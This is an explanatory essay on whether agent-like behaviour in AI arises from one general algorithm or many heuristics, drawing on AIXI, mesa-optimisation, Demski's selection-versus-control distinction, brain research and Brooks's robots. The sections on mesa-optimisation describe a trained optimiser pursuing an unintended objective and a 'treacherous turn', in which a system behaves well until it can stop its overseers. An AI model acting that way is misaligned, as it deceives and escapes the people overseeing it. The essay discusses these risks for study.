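# Whether agent-like behaviour comes from one general learning algorithm or from many heuristics

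## What the disagreement is about

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. A chess program fits this loose description, and so does a language model that books a flight by navigating a series of web pages. Many such systems today are neural networks, which are large arrays of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes their behaviour by hand. Instead, engineers choose a task and a way of scoring it, and a training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that improve the score. The engineers then have to find out, if they can, what the finished network computes in order to score well.

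Some researchers expect a capable agent to contain a single general algorithm for learning and planning, which it applies to whatever problem it faces. Others expect it to contain many approximate rules, each good in its own circumstances, which together produce behaviour that looks planned. Shard theory is one version of this second view, and describes learned values as influences that are active only in certain contexts. The answer matters for safety because a general planner with the wrong aim could pursue it skilfully in situations that its training never covered. Researchers also disagree about whether a collection of rules could do the same.

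Both camps want to explain agent-like behaviour, meaning behaviour that keeps moving towards some outcome in varied situations and despite obstacles. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

### An ant and a thermostat

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, describes an ant making its way home across a beach. He sketches its path, which is irregular but has an underlying direction. He suggests that someone who saw only the sketch might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or even a student's search for the proof of a theorem. The ant has only a general sense of where home lies, cannot see far ahead, and deals with each obstacle when it reaches it. Simon then imagines an ant-sized machine with a few built-in responses, such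 as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going around what it cannot cross, and asks how different its path would be from the ant's. He hypothesizes that the complexity of the path mostly reflects the complexity of the beach.

Responses of this kind are heuristics, which are rules or small circuits that work well enough in a limited range of situations. Simon notes a drawback, which is that the ant is easy to trap in deep detours. An animal that had a map of the beach and compared routes before setting out would avoid some of those detours. But on most days its path home would also wind, and the sketch of the path alone would not show which animal had walked it.

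*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat to explain the term *policy*, the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. One possible thermostat policy is to turn the heater on when the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action a in state s, so here π(on | s) is 1 for every temperature s below 70°F and 0 for the rest. This notation specifies which action follows which observation but not how the system gets from one to the other, so a lookup table, a formula and a long calculation about the future can all implement the same policy.

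A world model is an internal representation of how the environment works that a system can use to predict the results of actions. Search means comparing several candidate actions or plans before choosing one. Planning usually combines the two, with the system predicting where various courses of action would lead and choosing one based on those predictions. For example, Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, simulates many sequences of moves, often favouring the promising ones, and evaluates how well they turn out.

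A thermostat does none of this, and writers on agency disagree about whether it is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats it as a borderline case, because a description of its switching rule and a description of its goal are about equally simple. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to appraise what is significant, which excludes the thermostat. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary and what one takes its goal to be.

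*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a more revealing test, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. The paper applies the same test to reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The training process would adapt to a changed environment, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally would not. A network's apparent foresight may therefore reflect adaptation that happened during training.

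### Testing behaviour and testing mechanism

The behavioural test of agency is to block a system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it still gets there. William James (1918) illustrates this in *The Principles of Psychology* by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never travel round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it to reach her.

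James also reports experiments that make the test look less decisive. The physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and trapped them under water beneath a glass bell. The frogs often swam back down and escaped under the rim. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the spot with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists of the time inferred that even these lower nervous centres must have purposes. One could as easily infer that a fairly simple nervous mechanism can reach a fixed end by varied means. James compares the regularity of the spinal frog's movements to that of a jumping-jack.

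The mechanistic test is whether a system internally represents outcomes and compares plans for reaching them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires part of this for agency, namely that a system represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) examines the fuller capacity people use in everyday deliberation, which includes comparing the consequences of alternative actions. It contrasts this with what Russell and Norvig, in their textbook, call simple reflex agents, which apply fixed condition-action rules to what they currently perceive.

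A system can pass the behavioural test and fail the mechanistic one. Simon's imagined machine gets round many obstacles without representing any route. A more impressive example is the network that proposes moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. *Agents and Devices* points out that this network plays at a high level even without the tree search that normally accompanies it. The easiest way to predict its play is to suppose that it wants to win, yet the paper classes it as entirely reactive. That classification is uncertain, because a large network might carry out something like a search within its layers, and only an examination of its internals could settle whether it does.

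*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it crosses small grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and got through in every run, roughly as a goal-directed agent would. With no door and no use for the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This looks very much like a heuristic that usually helps. The researchers also decoded a coarse map of the maze and action plans several steps long from the network's internal activity. This is evidence of something more than reflexes, but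 a decodable plan does not by itself show that the network compared it with any other.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can give an objective answer. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it was looking for some. A mouse that does run to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Inspecting a system's internals does not settle which goal it has, because someone must still decide how finely to specify the goal. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system. This seems right about attributing particular goals, but it applies less to the narrower question of whether a network compares candidate plans. That question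 is about the network's computation and can have an answer even where observers disagree about what the plans are for.

### Three things "one algorithm" can mean

Some of the disagreement is verbal. People who hold that one learning algorithm lies behind general intelligence can mean at least three things.

The *training claim* is that one training algorithm, given enough data and computing power, suffices to build capable systems. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended something close to it in the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He argued that neural networks had improved for some 70 years as people applied more computing power and made relatively few big changes to the algorithms, so human-level generality might not need a new paradigm. He was unsure how much structure designers would have to build in, and thought it really hard for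 a network to learn something like Monte Carlo tree search by itself.

The two camps disagree about the *network claim*, that the trained network contains one general algorithm and uses it across many domains.

The *brain claim* is that the human brain runs one general learning algorithm. Simon makes a similar claim in his chapter when he extends his argument about the ant to people. He proposes that human thinking rests on only a few intrinsic characteristics and that everything else is learned. This proposal is easier to defend because he counts a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. If memory is counted as part of the person, the person looks far less simple, because memory may hold an enormous stock of learned rules. A small general mechanism that draws on such a stock could be described as one algorithm or as many heuristics, and some of the argument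 about artificial networks has the same ambiguity.

The training claim does not imply the network claim. Gradient descent is a single procedure, but it reinforces any adjustment that improves the score. If a circuit for spotting one kind of threat in chess helps a little, and a circuit for a common endgame helps a little more, training can accumulate both, along with thousands of others, without ever assembling a planner. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a rough analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced both plants, which in the paper's account merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected, and humans, whose behaviour comes partly from goal-directed optimisation in the brain. We can therefore infer little about what a process produces from the fact that it is a single process. The brain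 claim does not imply the network claim either. It would show that a general algorithm is possible and that evolution found it, but not that gradient descent on some other set of tasks will.

Ngo's position shows how someone might move from the training claim towards the network claim. He said that a system can memorise many heuristics in a narrow domain, but that long time horizons, a wide range of environments or a shortage of data call for something more efficient. This argument concerns what broad competence requires, and it leaves open whether training favours a compact search procedure over a larger set of rules. Ngo also saw no fundamental difference between explicit reasoning and pattern matching, which is a reason to be wary of treating the two pictures as exhaustive.

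### Mesa-optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues stated a strong form of the network claim precisely. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm such as gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights. They call this algorithm the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser* (the prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training.

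The definition concerns only internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioural objective*, for the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve, and even a brick trivially has one. A large collection of heuristics could have a rich behavioural objective and no mesa-objective, as with the frog or the ant.

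To illustrate the worry, they imagine an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching doors in mazes, where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. Its capabilities have carried over to the new setting, but the intended objective has not. A crude rule of heading for anything red would make the same mistake in an open room. An optimiser and the crude rule should behave differently when the way to the red object is long and unfamiliar, because an optimiser could work out a route, while the crude rule might leave the agent stuck.

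Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean a network that implements an optimisation process, not a small agent inside the network. In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In a later interview on AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define.

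### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 definition, Abram Demski argues that the definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimisation. In *selection*, a process can try any candidate and gets a score for each, and only its final output matters. Gradient descent on a network's weights is an example. In *control*, a system uses feedback to steer through a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly ten paths and keep the best one. Every adjustment matters and affects which options remain, and in general a controller need not represent its target anywhere.

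Demski discusses several examples. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators and is neither a selector nor much of a controller. A thermostat corrects deviations. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, and achieves complicated goals that don't appear to be written down anywhere inside it. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model while computing its course from a formula. If so, it represents both its objective and the world, but it still falls outside the 2019 definition because it doesn't compare candidates. A chess program is a controller in the actual game, where each move is final, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many possibilities first.

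Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. If he is right, a network made entirely of heuristics could be a strong agent in the controller's sense without containing a mesa-optimiser. He thinks such a system might be severely misaligned, though probably not through an explicitly planned *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. He adds that nobody understands mesa-optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

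Demski says that his distinction between selection and control is rough. He tries to sharpen it by asking how good the feedback is, whether earlier choices alter later ones, and whether only the end result counts, but he finds awkward cases for each. Selection and control can also contain each other, since training selects controllers and an efficient search must control how it uses a limited number of trials. One reader replied that a system whose world model is badly wrong may search for good plans and still optimise nothing in its actual environment. Still, Demski observes that the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

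## The case for one general algorithm

### The mathematical ideal

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that starts knowing nothing specific about its surroundings and learns to act well in them. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. It shows what a fully general algorithm would look like if computing power were unlimited.

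At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. If it knew how the environment responds to every action, it could calculate the expected reward of every policy and follow the best one. Hutter regards this case as ordinary decision theory. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

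To deal with this, Hutter uses a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, meaning every environment whose behaviour some computer program could reproduce. Hypotheses with shorter programs start with higher probabilities. After each turn, AIXI raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the rest. It then averages over all of them to find the plan with the highest expected reward, and takes the first step of that plan. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action that reduces AIXI's uncertainty often leads to enough later reward to justify it, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment.

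Hutter and Shane Legg, who both now work at Google DeepMind, turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they survey psychologists' definitions and condense them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about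 one in a million. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the intelligence-test question of what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but hardly anyone would think 58 is a better answer.

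They also rank some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner scores higher because it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, usually repeats whatever worked best, and acts at random one time in ten. If the table also covers the previous two turns, the agent can learn to alternate between two actions when alternating is rewarded. If it plans two steps ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward but the ride down gives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given on that turn.

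None of these improvements involves knowledge of slides or any other particular subject. A longer memory or a further look ahead helps in countless environments at once, which is much of the appeal of the one-algorithm view. But Legg and Hutter say explicitly that the formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the possible score. An enormous library of special-purpose policies could therefore come close to the maximum if it could reliably recognise which environment it was in. AIXI is proof that a general algorithm can have a short specification, but it doesn't follow that every highly capable agent must contain one.

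### Can anything real approach it?

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Hutter therefore proposed a cut-down version, AIXItl, which is at least as intelligent, by his measure, as any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t. AIXItl's computing time is of the order t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is around 10^30.

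Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, offer a more practical reply, suggesting that training a very large network to predict internet-scale data can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, one that improves with scale. A network that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely continuations need fewer bits to record. Explicit planning could then be added. They call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of present models.

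They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's architecture and training algorithm together, not with a finished language model. So even if prediction training approximates AIXI, that supports the claim about training, not the claim about the network. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with reinforcement learning come to make decisions implicitly.

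The no-free-lunch theorems also raise doubt about whether a general learner is possible even in principle. According to one version, no single learner can achieve high accuracy on every problem. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 0000 and every continuation is equally likely. Half of the continuations begin with 0 and half with 1, so no method of guessing does better than chance. Many people have concluded that engineers must choose a suitable learner for each problem by hand.

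*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) contains a good reply to David Wolpert's 1996 no free lunch theorem. The theorem assumes data drawn uniformly from all the possibilities, and almost none of that data has any pattern. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. Real datasets, by contrast, compress very well. The paper also reports that modern neural networks favour patterns of low complexity, and that networks designed for images have a bias towards simplicity that is useful even on tables of data quite unlike images.

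Even on this reply, a general learner needs a bias that suits its world, and AIXI's preference for short programs is such a bias. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to motivate their measure. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some universal priors (AIXI's starting probabilities) are bad enough that it never settles into acting optimally, though adding deliberate exploration can help. Still, a preference for simplicity is a very weak assumption compared with built-in knowledge of grammar or chess. The theorems rule out a learner with no assumptions at all, but few people on either side want to defend one.

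In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg himself proved a result that looks more damaging. He considers predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor p, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, in which each symbol is the opposite of what p guesses after reading the earlier ones. Yet the program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than p, since it needs only a copy of p and an instruction to flip each guess.

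Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least roughly n. Legg extends the result to reinforcement learning, because an agent that seeks reward has to predict it. He concludes that no theory of prediction that a computer could use is both elegant and highly general. He also proves that beyond a certain complexity, probably on the order of 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular predictor can learn all sequences up to that complexity, even when it can. He thinks developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

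Another result in the same paper severely limits how far this one supports the heuristics view. Legg describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After receiving n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps, discards those whose output disagrees with the symbols so far, and uses the first remaining program to predict the next symbol. It fails only on sequences that take so much computation that an agent is unlikely to encounter them.

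However, this predictor needs around 10^60 steps to make its next guess after only 100 symbols. Legg notes that his theorem holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a predictor with limited computing time will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more computation to generate than its own guesses. A short algorithm can be extremely general if it has unlimited time, but a real agent has to answer quickly, so it probably has to make up for the missing time with stored knowledge or good guesses about which patterns it will meet.

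### What the brain suggests

Some neuroscientists think that a single learning procedure accounts for most of what brains can do. In the 1970s Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the large outer part of the mammalian brain, is built from one small arrangement of neurons, repeated many times. Jeff Hawkins later popularised the idea in his book *On Intelligence*. The human neocortex has about 2 million copies if one counts "cortical columns", or 200 million if one counts "minicolumns". The neocortex deals with vision, language, mathematics and the control of movement. If its structure is much the same throughout, it probably learns all of these in much the same way. Regions of the cortex do differ in well-known respects, but the differences could resemble the settings that engineers adjust when they apply one learning algorithm to different tasks.

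Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, named this view the *universal learning machine* in 2015. He holds that people are born with one powerful and versatile learning algorithm and use it to learn language, physics, biology and social life from experience.

Steven Pinker, Gary Marcus and others hold nearly the opposite view, *evolved modularity*. They think the brain consists largely of innate mechanisms for particular purposes, such as acquiring language or reasoning about living things. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, set out the case for this view before criticising it. When a problem recurs over many generations and comes with reliable cues, natural selection can produce a module that solves it quickly and automatically. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby add that a general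 mechanism would be inept at everything. It would also face what philosophers call the frame problem. A creature with no built-in sense of relevance could do countless things at any moment, and could not tell which problems it needed to solve or when it had solved them.

Chiappe and MacDonald accept that modules are the best solution to problems that stay the same, such as finding one's way in three-dimensional space. They object that a module matches a characteristic kind of input to a characteristic output, and a new problem by definition has no established match. Yet people solve new problems all the time. Chiappe and MacDonald argue that human ancestors had to, because the climate of the last million years swung unpredictably between forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades. They also cite studies that link relatively larger forebrains in birds with more frequent feeding innovations,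 such as crows using cars to crack nuts.

They answer the frame problem with motivation. A hungry child does not have to consider everything it could do, because hunger makes food the goal, and the end of hunger shows that the child has succeeded. Evolution can set a goal in this way without setting how the child reaches it. The child might cry for its mother, copy another child or work out an elaborate plan.

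Chiappe and MacDonald's most vivid example is an experiment by the biologist Bernd Heinrich, who hung meat from a perch on a long string and let ravens try to get it. A raven has to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence is new. Some ravens did it suddenly, without gradual trial and error, and Heinrich concluded that they imagine courses of action and judge them before trying any. He inferred this from their behaviour, and there is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Once a bird has made the first pull, a rule like "repeat whatever brings the meat closer" would produce the rest. The argument that modules alone cannot deal with new problems still seems sound. It is weaker as an argument for one general algorithm, because a collection of learned rules is also more flexible than a collection of innate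 ones. Chiappe and MacDonald favour a middle position, in which general intelligence works on information that modules supply.

Some psychologists would cite test scores as evidence for one general algorithm. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Legg and Hutter note that *g* is only a statistical correlation, so it is compatible with an intelligence that has many parts.

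Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, thinks each school is right about part of the brain. He expects to find powerful, large-scale learning algorithms in a learning subsystem made up of the neocortex, striatum, thalamus, cerebellum and some related structures. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small components that the genome specifies, and these calculate the rewards that guide what the rest of the brain pursues. These innate components can be crude. Some evidence suggests that the human brainstem has an inborn face detector, but it seems to detect three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Cannell proposes that simple detectors like this respond to the same things as the much better concepts the brain has learned, and so help the brain find those concepts and connect them to innate drives.

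Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how many drives are innate. Byrnes thinks people have an innate desire for social status. Cannell thinks children learn to seek it early, through a more general drive to keep their options open. But Byrnes guessed that a person's full reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell found that reasonable. So even Cannell, a strong advocate of a universal learning machine, attaches it to a fairly complicated set of innate preferences.

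This division closely resembles reinforcement learning, with the learning subsystem as the training algorithm. An adult's skills would then correspond to what a trained network has learned, and a uniform cortex could acquire thousands of specialised habits. Unlike a trained network in this comparison, a person keeps learning while acting. This difference supports the one-algorithm view, because an artificial agent that had to do the same would need some of the general learner in the finished system.

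### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, but that search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computing power, did better in the long run.

Genewein and colleagues explain why this might be so. They use "search" more broadly than this report does, to include both learning, as a search through possible models of the world, and planning, as a search through possible futures. If intelligence is essentially search in this sense, more computing power allows more search and therefore more intelligence. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5, while better algorithms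 have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these changes increase the effective computation available roughly tenfold each year, though they stress that each figure is uncertain.

Genewein and colleagues add a qualification that gives some support to the many-heuristics view. Brute-force search fails on almost everything beyond toy problems, even chess. Progress came from making search more efficient through better initial assumptions, heuristics that narrow the space of possibilities, and learned estimates of how good a position is, which reduce how far ahead the search must look. Similarly, they attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes and only a few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

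The history seems to show that engineers should not write an agent's knowledge by hand, but this again supports only the training claim. A chess engine that evaluates positions with a trained network still needs heuristics, even though it learned them instead of taking them from a grandmaster.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, does make a claim about the finished system. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, published in 2023, he argues that general intelligence is a binary property. A system either has the algorithm for it or lacks it, and a system that has it works in a qualitatively different way. (He allows that its abilities might take some time to catch up with its mechanism.)

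Ruthenis draws analogies to Turing-completeness and probability theory. A system of rules is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A system that falls slightly short of the requirement cannot do this, however much memory it has. In probability theory, a few reasonable requirements on how to reason under uncertainty are enough to determine the rules of probability, and a reasoner that departs from those rules runs into serious trouble. Ruthenis infers that an important capability can be all or nothing, and that there may be only one way to implement it.

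He then argues that general intelligence is like this. People can model anything that mathematics can describe, and can simplify a complicated system by treating it as a single higher-level thing, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market. Any agent needs this ability, he says, because the world is far too large for its mind to represent in full detail. Each level of description also has its own rules, so an agent cannot know in advance what kind of thing it will need to understand next.

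Ruthenis describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator". In a new environment, it quickly arrives at guidelines for doing well, without much trial and error. In the discussion below his post, he asks readers to imagine forgetting noughts and crosses entirely, hearing the rules again, and having an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. Most people would see from the rules almost at once that the centre square is a good one to take, rather than spend the hour playing random games in their heads. This ability always needs a goal as input, which makes it much like what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls general-purpose search.

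On this account, a mind can have many heuristics and also one general algorithm, which decides when to rely on a heuristic and makes new ones when the existing ones don't work. Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 had the heuristics without the algorithm. A model told that a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", equals −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. He suggested that it does this by putting new values into modules already built during training, and that more abstract modules of the same kind explain the rest of its abilities.

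The Turing-completeness analogy supports less than he wants. As one commenter on the post points out, the threshold is extremely low. A computer with a single type of instruction can meet it, and so can some simple grids of cells that follow fixed rules. A system that crosses it can run any program in principle, but crossing it doesn't help find a useful one. If cognition is similar, AI systems may have crossed the threshold decades ago, and nearly all progress since then would have come from better programs and more knowledge. As evidence, the commenter cites AIXI, which plans with every possible model of the world. Attempts to approximate it have produced smaller gains than other improvements have.

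Ruthenis replies that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. He describes general intelligence as a planning algorithm that can use any new concept the system constructs, and that becomes useful only when the system already has a large stock of concepts and heuristics. This is a better position, but it gives up much of what the analogy was meant to show. A planner might be able to use some new concepts and not others, or use them well in some domains and badly in others. Ruthenis says the planner inherits its all-or-nothing character from Turing-completeness, but it is hard to see why. An ability can come in degrees even when it depends on a binary requirement, just as cars all need an engine but differ greatly in speed.

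The analogy with probability theory has a similar problem. Probability theory may well be the unique standard for correct reasoning under uncertainty, but that doesn't imply a unique mechanism, because exact calculation usually takes far too much computation and real reasoners approximate it by many methods, with varying accuracy. In the formal theory, too, Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as a continuum, and Legg and Hutter's series of simple agents improves step by step. Ruthenis could fairly answer that these are measures of performance, and that an agent that begins to plan two steps ahead has gained a new mechanism even if its score rises only slightly. So it could be true that some decisive component is either present or absent, but the analogies don't establish it.

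Behaviour is unlikely to settle the question either. In 2023 Ruthenis took the lack of scientific breakthroughs from language models as some evidence that they had no general algorithm. That evidence has since weakened. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI achievements a proof about the breakdown of solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Perhaps these systems have acquired the general algorithm, or perhaps heuristics can achieve more than Ruthenis supposed. He had warned that a weak general intelligence would be very hard to tell from an advanced collection of heuristics.

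Ruthenis and the commenter also disagree about what separates people from other animals. Ruthenis thinks people have the general algorithm and other animals don't. He points out that humans always seem able to work out why an animal's behaviour succeeds, which he would not expect if human thought were just another set of specialised abilities. The commenter thinks many animals learn and plan in much the same way as people, and that people can do more because language and culture let each generation add to what earlier ones had learned. This is close to the economist Robin Hanson's position in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress. If the commenter is right, people do have a general algorithm, but so do many other animals, and the algorithm doesn't explain much of what people can do.

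## The case for many heuristics

### How rules can act like an agent

Ruthenis thinks a set of heuristics needs a general algorithm to direct it. Those who disagree have to explain how rules that each handle one kind of situation could keep a system moving towards an outcome without such an algorithm. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that do this in simple cases. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he contrasts them with classical AI programs, which produce no behaviour until many modules, such as perception and reasoning, are combined. Each module in Brooks's robots connects sensing to action and produces some behaviour by itself.

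The rules have to cover the situations that the robot will meet. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a reflex that halted it when something was right in front of it. Another rule treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with nearer obstacles pushing harder, and added up the pushes to get a direction. With only these rules, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. A second layer of rules made it wander by picking a random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third made it look for distant places and head for them. Each rule needs very little information, so a rule for avoiding walls, for example, doesn't need to include their colour.

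The rules also need a way to settle conflicts, because the route to a distant place may lead straight through a chair. Brooks's method, the *subsumption architecture*, arranges the rules in layers. A newer layer can block an older layer's signal or substitute its own, but only for two ticks of the robot's clock, which is less than a tenth of a second on most of the robots, so control returns to the older layer if the newer one stops sending signals. The robot Allen added the heading towards its destination to the pushes from nearby obstacles, so it swerved round the chair while still tending towards its destination.

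Feedback from the world corrects the errors that result. When Allen swerved off course, its third layer measured how far the robot had actually moved and adjusted the heading, so no part of Allen had to predict the swerve. Brooks's slogan for this was "the world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough.

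Some rules determine when other rules apply. Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, had a rule that let its legs yield to rough ground and another that turned the first off based on readings from a tilt sensor. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams whose whole control program took up 1,300 bytes, normally looked for a dark spot and stayed there. If it heard a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, a second rule suppressed the first and sent it towards where the noise had been. When that rule timed out, Squirt looked for darkness again. It therefore drifted towards wherever people were active and hid nearby, as if it were spying on them.

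Rules can also make up for each other's failures. Brooks describes a program that followed moving objects without any representation of an object. It combined two poor vision routines. One tracked a patch of the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but gave many false signals, especially when the robot was moving. By switching between them whenever one failed, the robot reliably followed a rubbish bin on a string, a mug and a pink plastic flamingo.

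### Herbert and the soda cans

Brooks's best example is Herbert, a robot that wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its control system comes from *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (1989), Jonathan Connell's doctoral thesis, which Brooks supervised. Herbert had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system for measuring depth, and an arm with its own sensors. Fifteen separate behaviours controlled the arm.

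The robot Herbert first wandered, avoiding obstacles and following walls. When its laser system detected something shaped like a soda can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with the can, without signalling to the arm that a can was there. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to move. This movement triggered other behaviours, which searched for the can with the arm's own sensors and placed the hand's two fingers on either side of it. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and a reflex closed the hand. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

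The modules that generated Herbert's behaviour exchanged no messages. Each took input from sensors and sent its output to a network that settled conflicts over the motors. The steps came in the right order because each one changed the world in a way that set off the next, though someone watching would naturally suppose that Herbert had planned them.

This arrangement made Herbert opportunistic. If a person put a can into its hand, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, just as they did when Herbert found a can on its own. A robot that followed a stored sequence of steps would have needed a way to detect that it could skip most of them. Herbert also coped with many different cluttered desks and could respond if something approached on a collision course.

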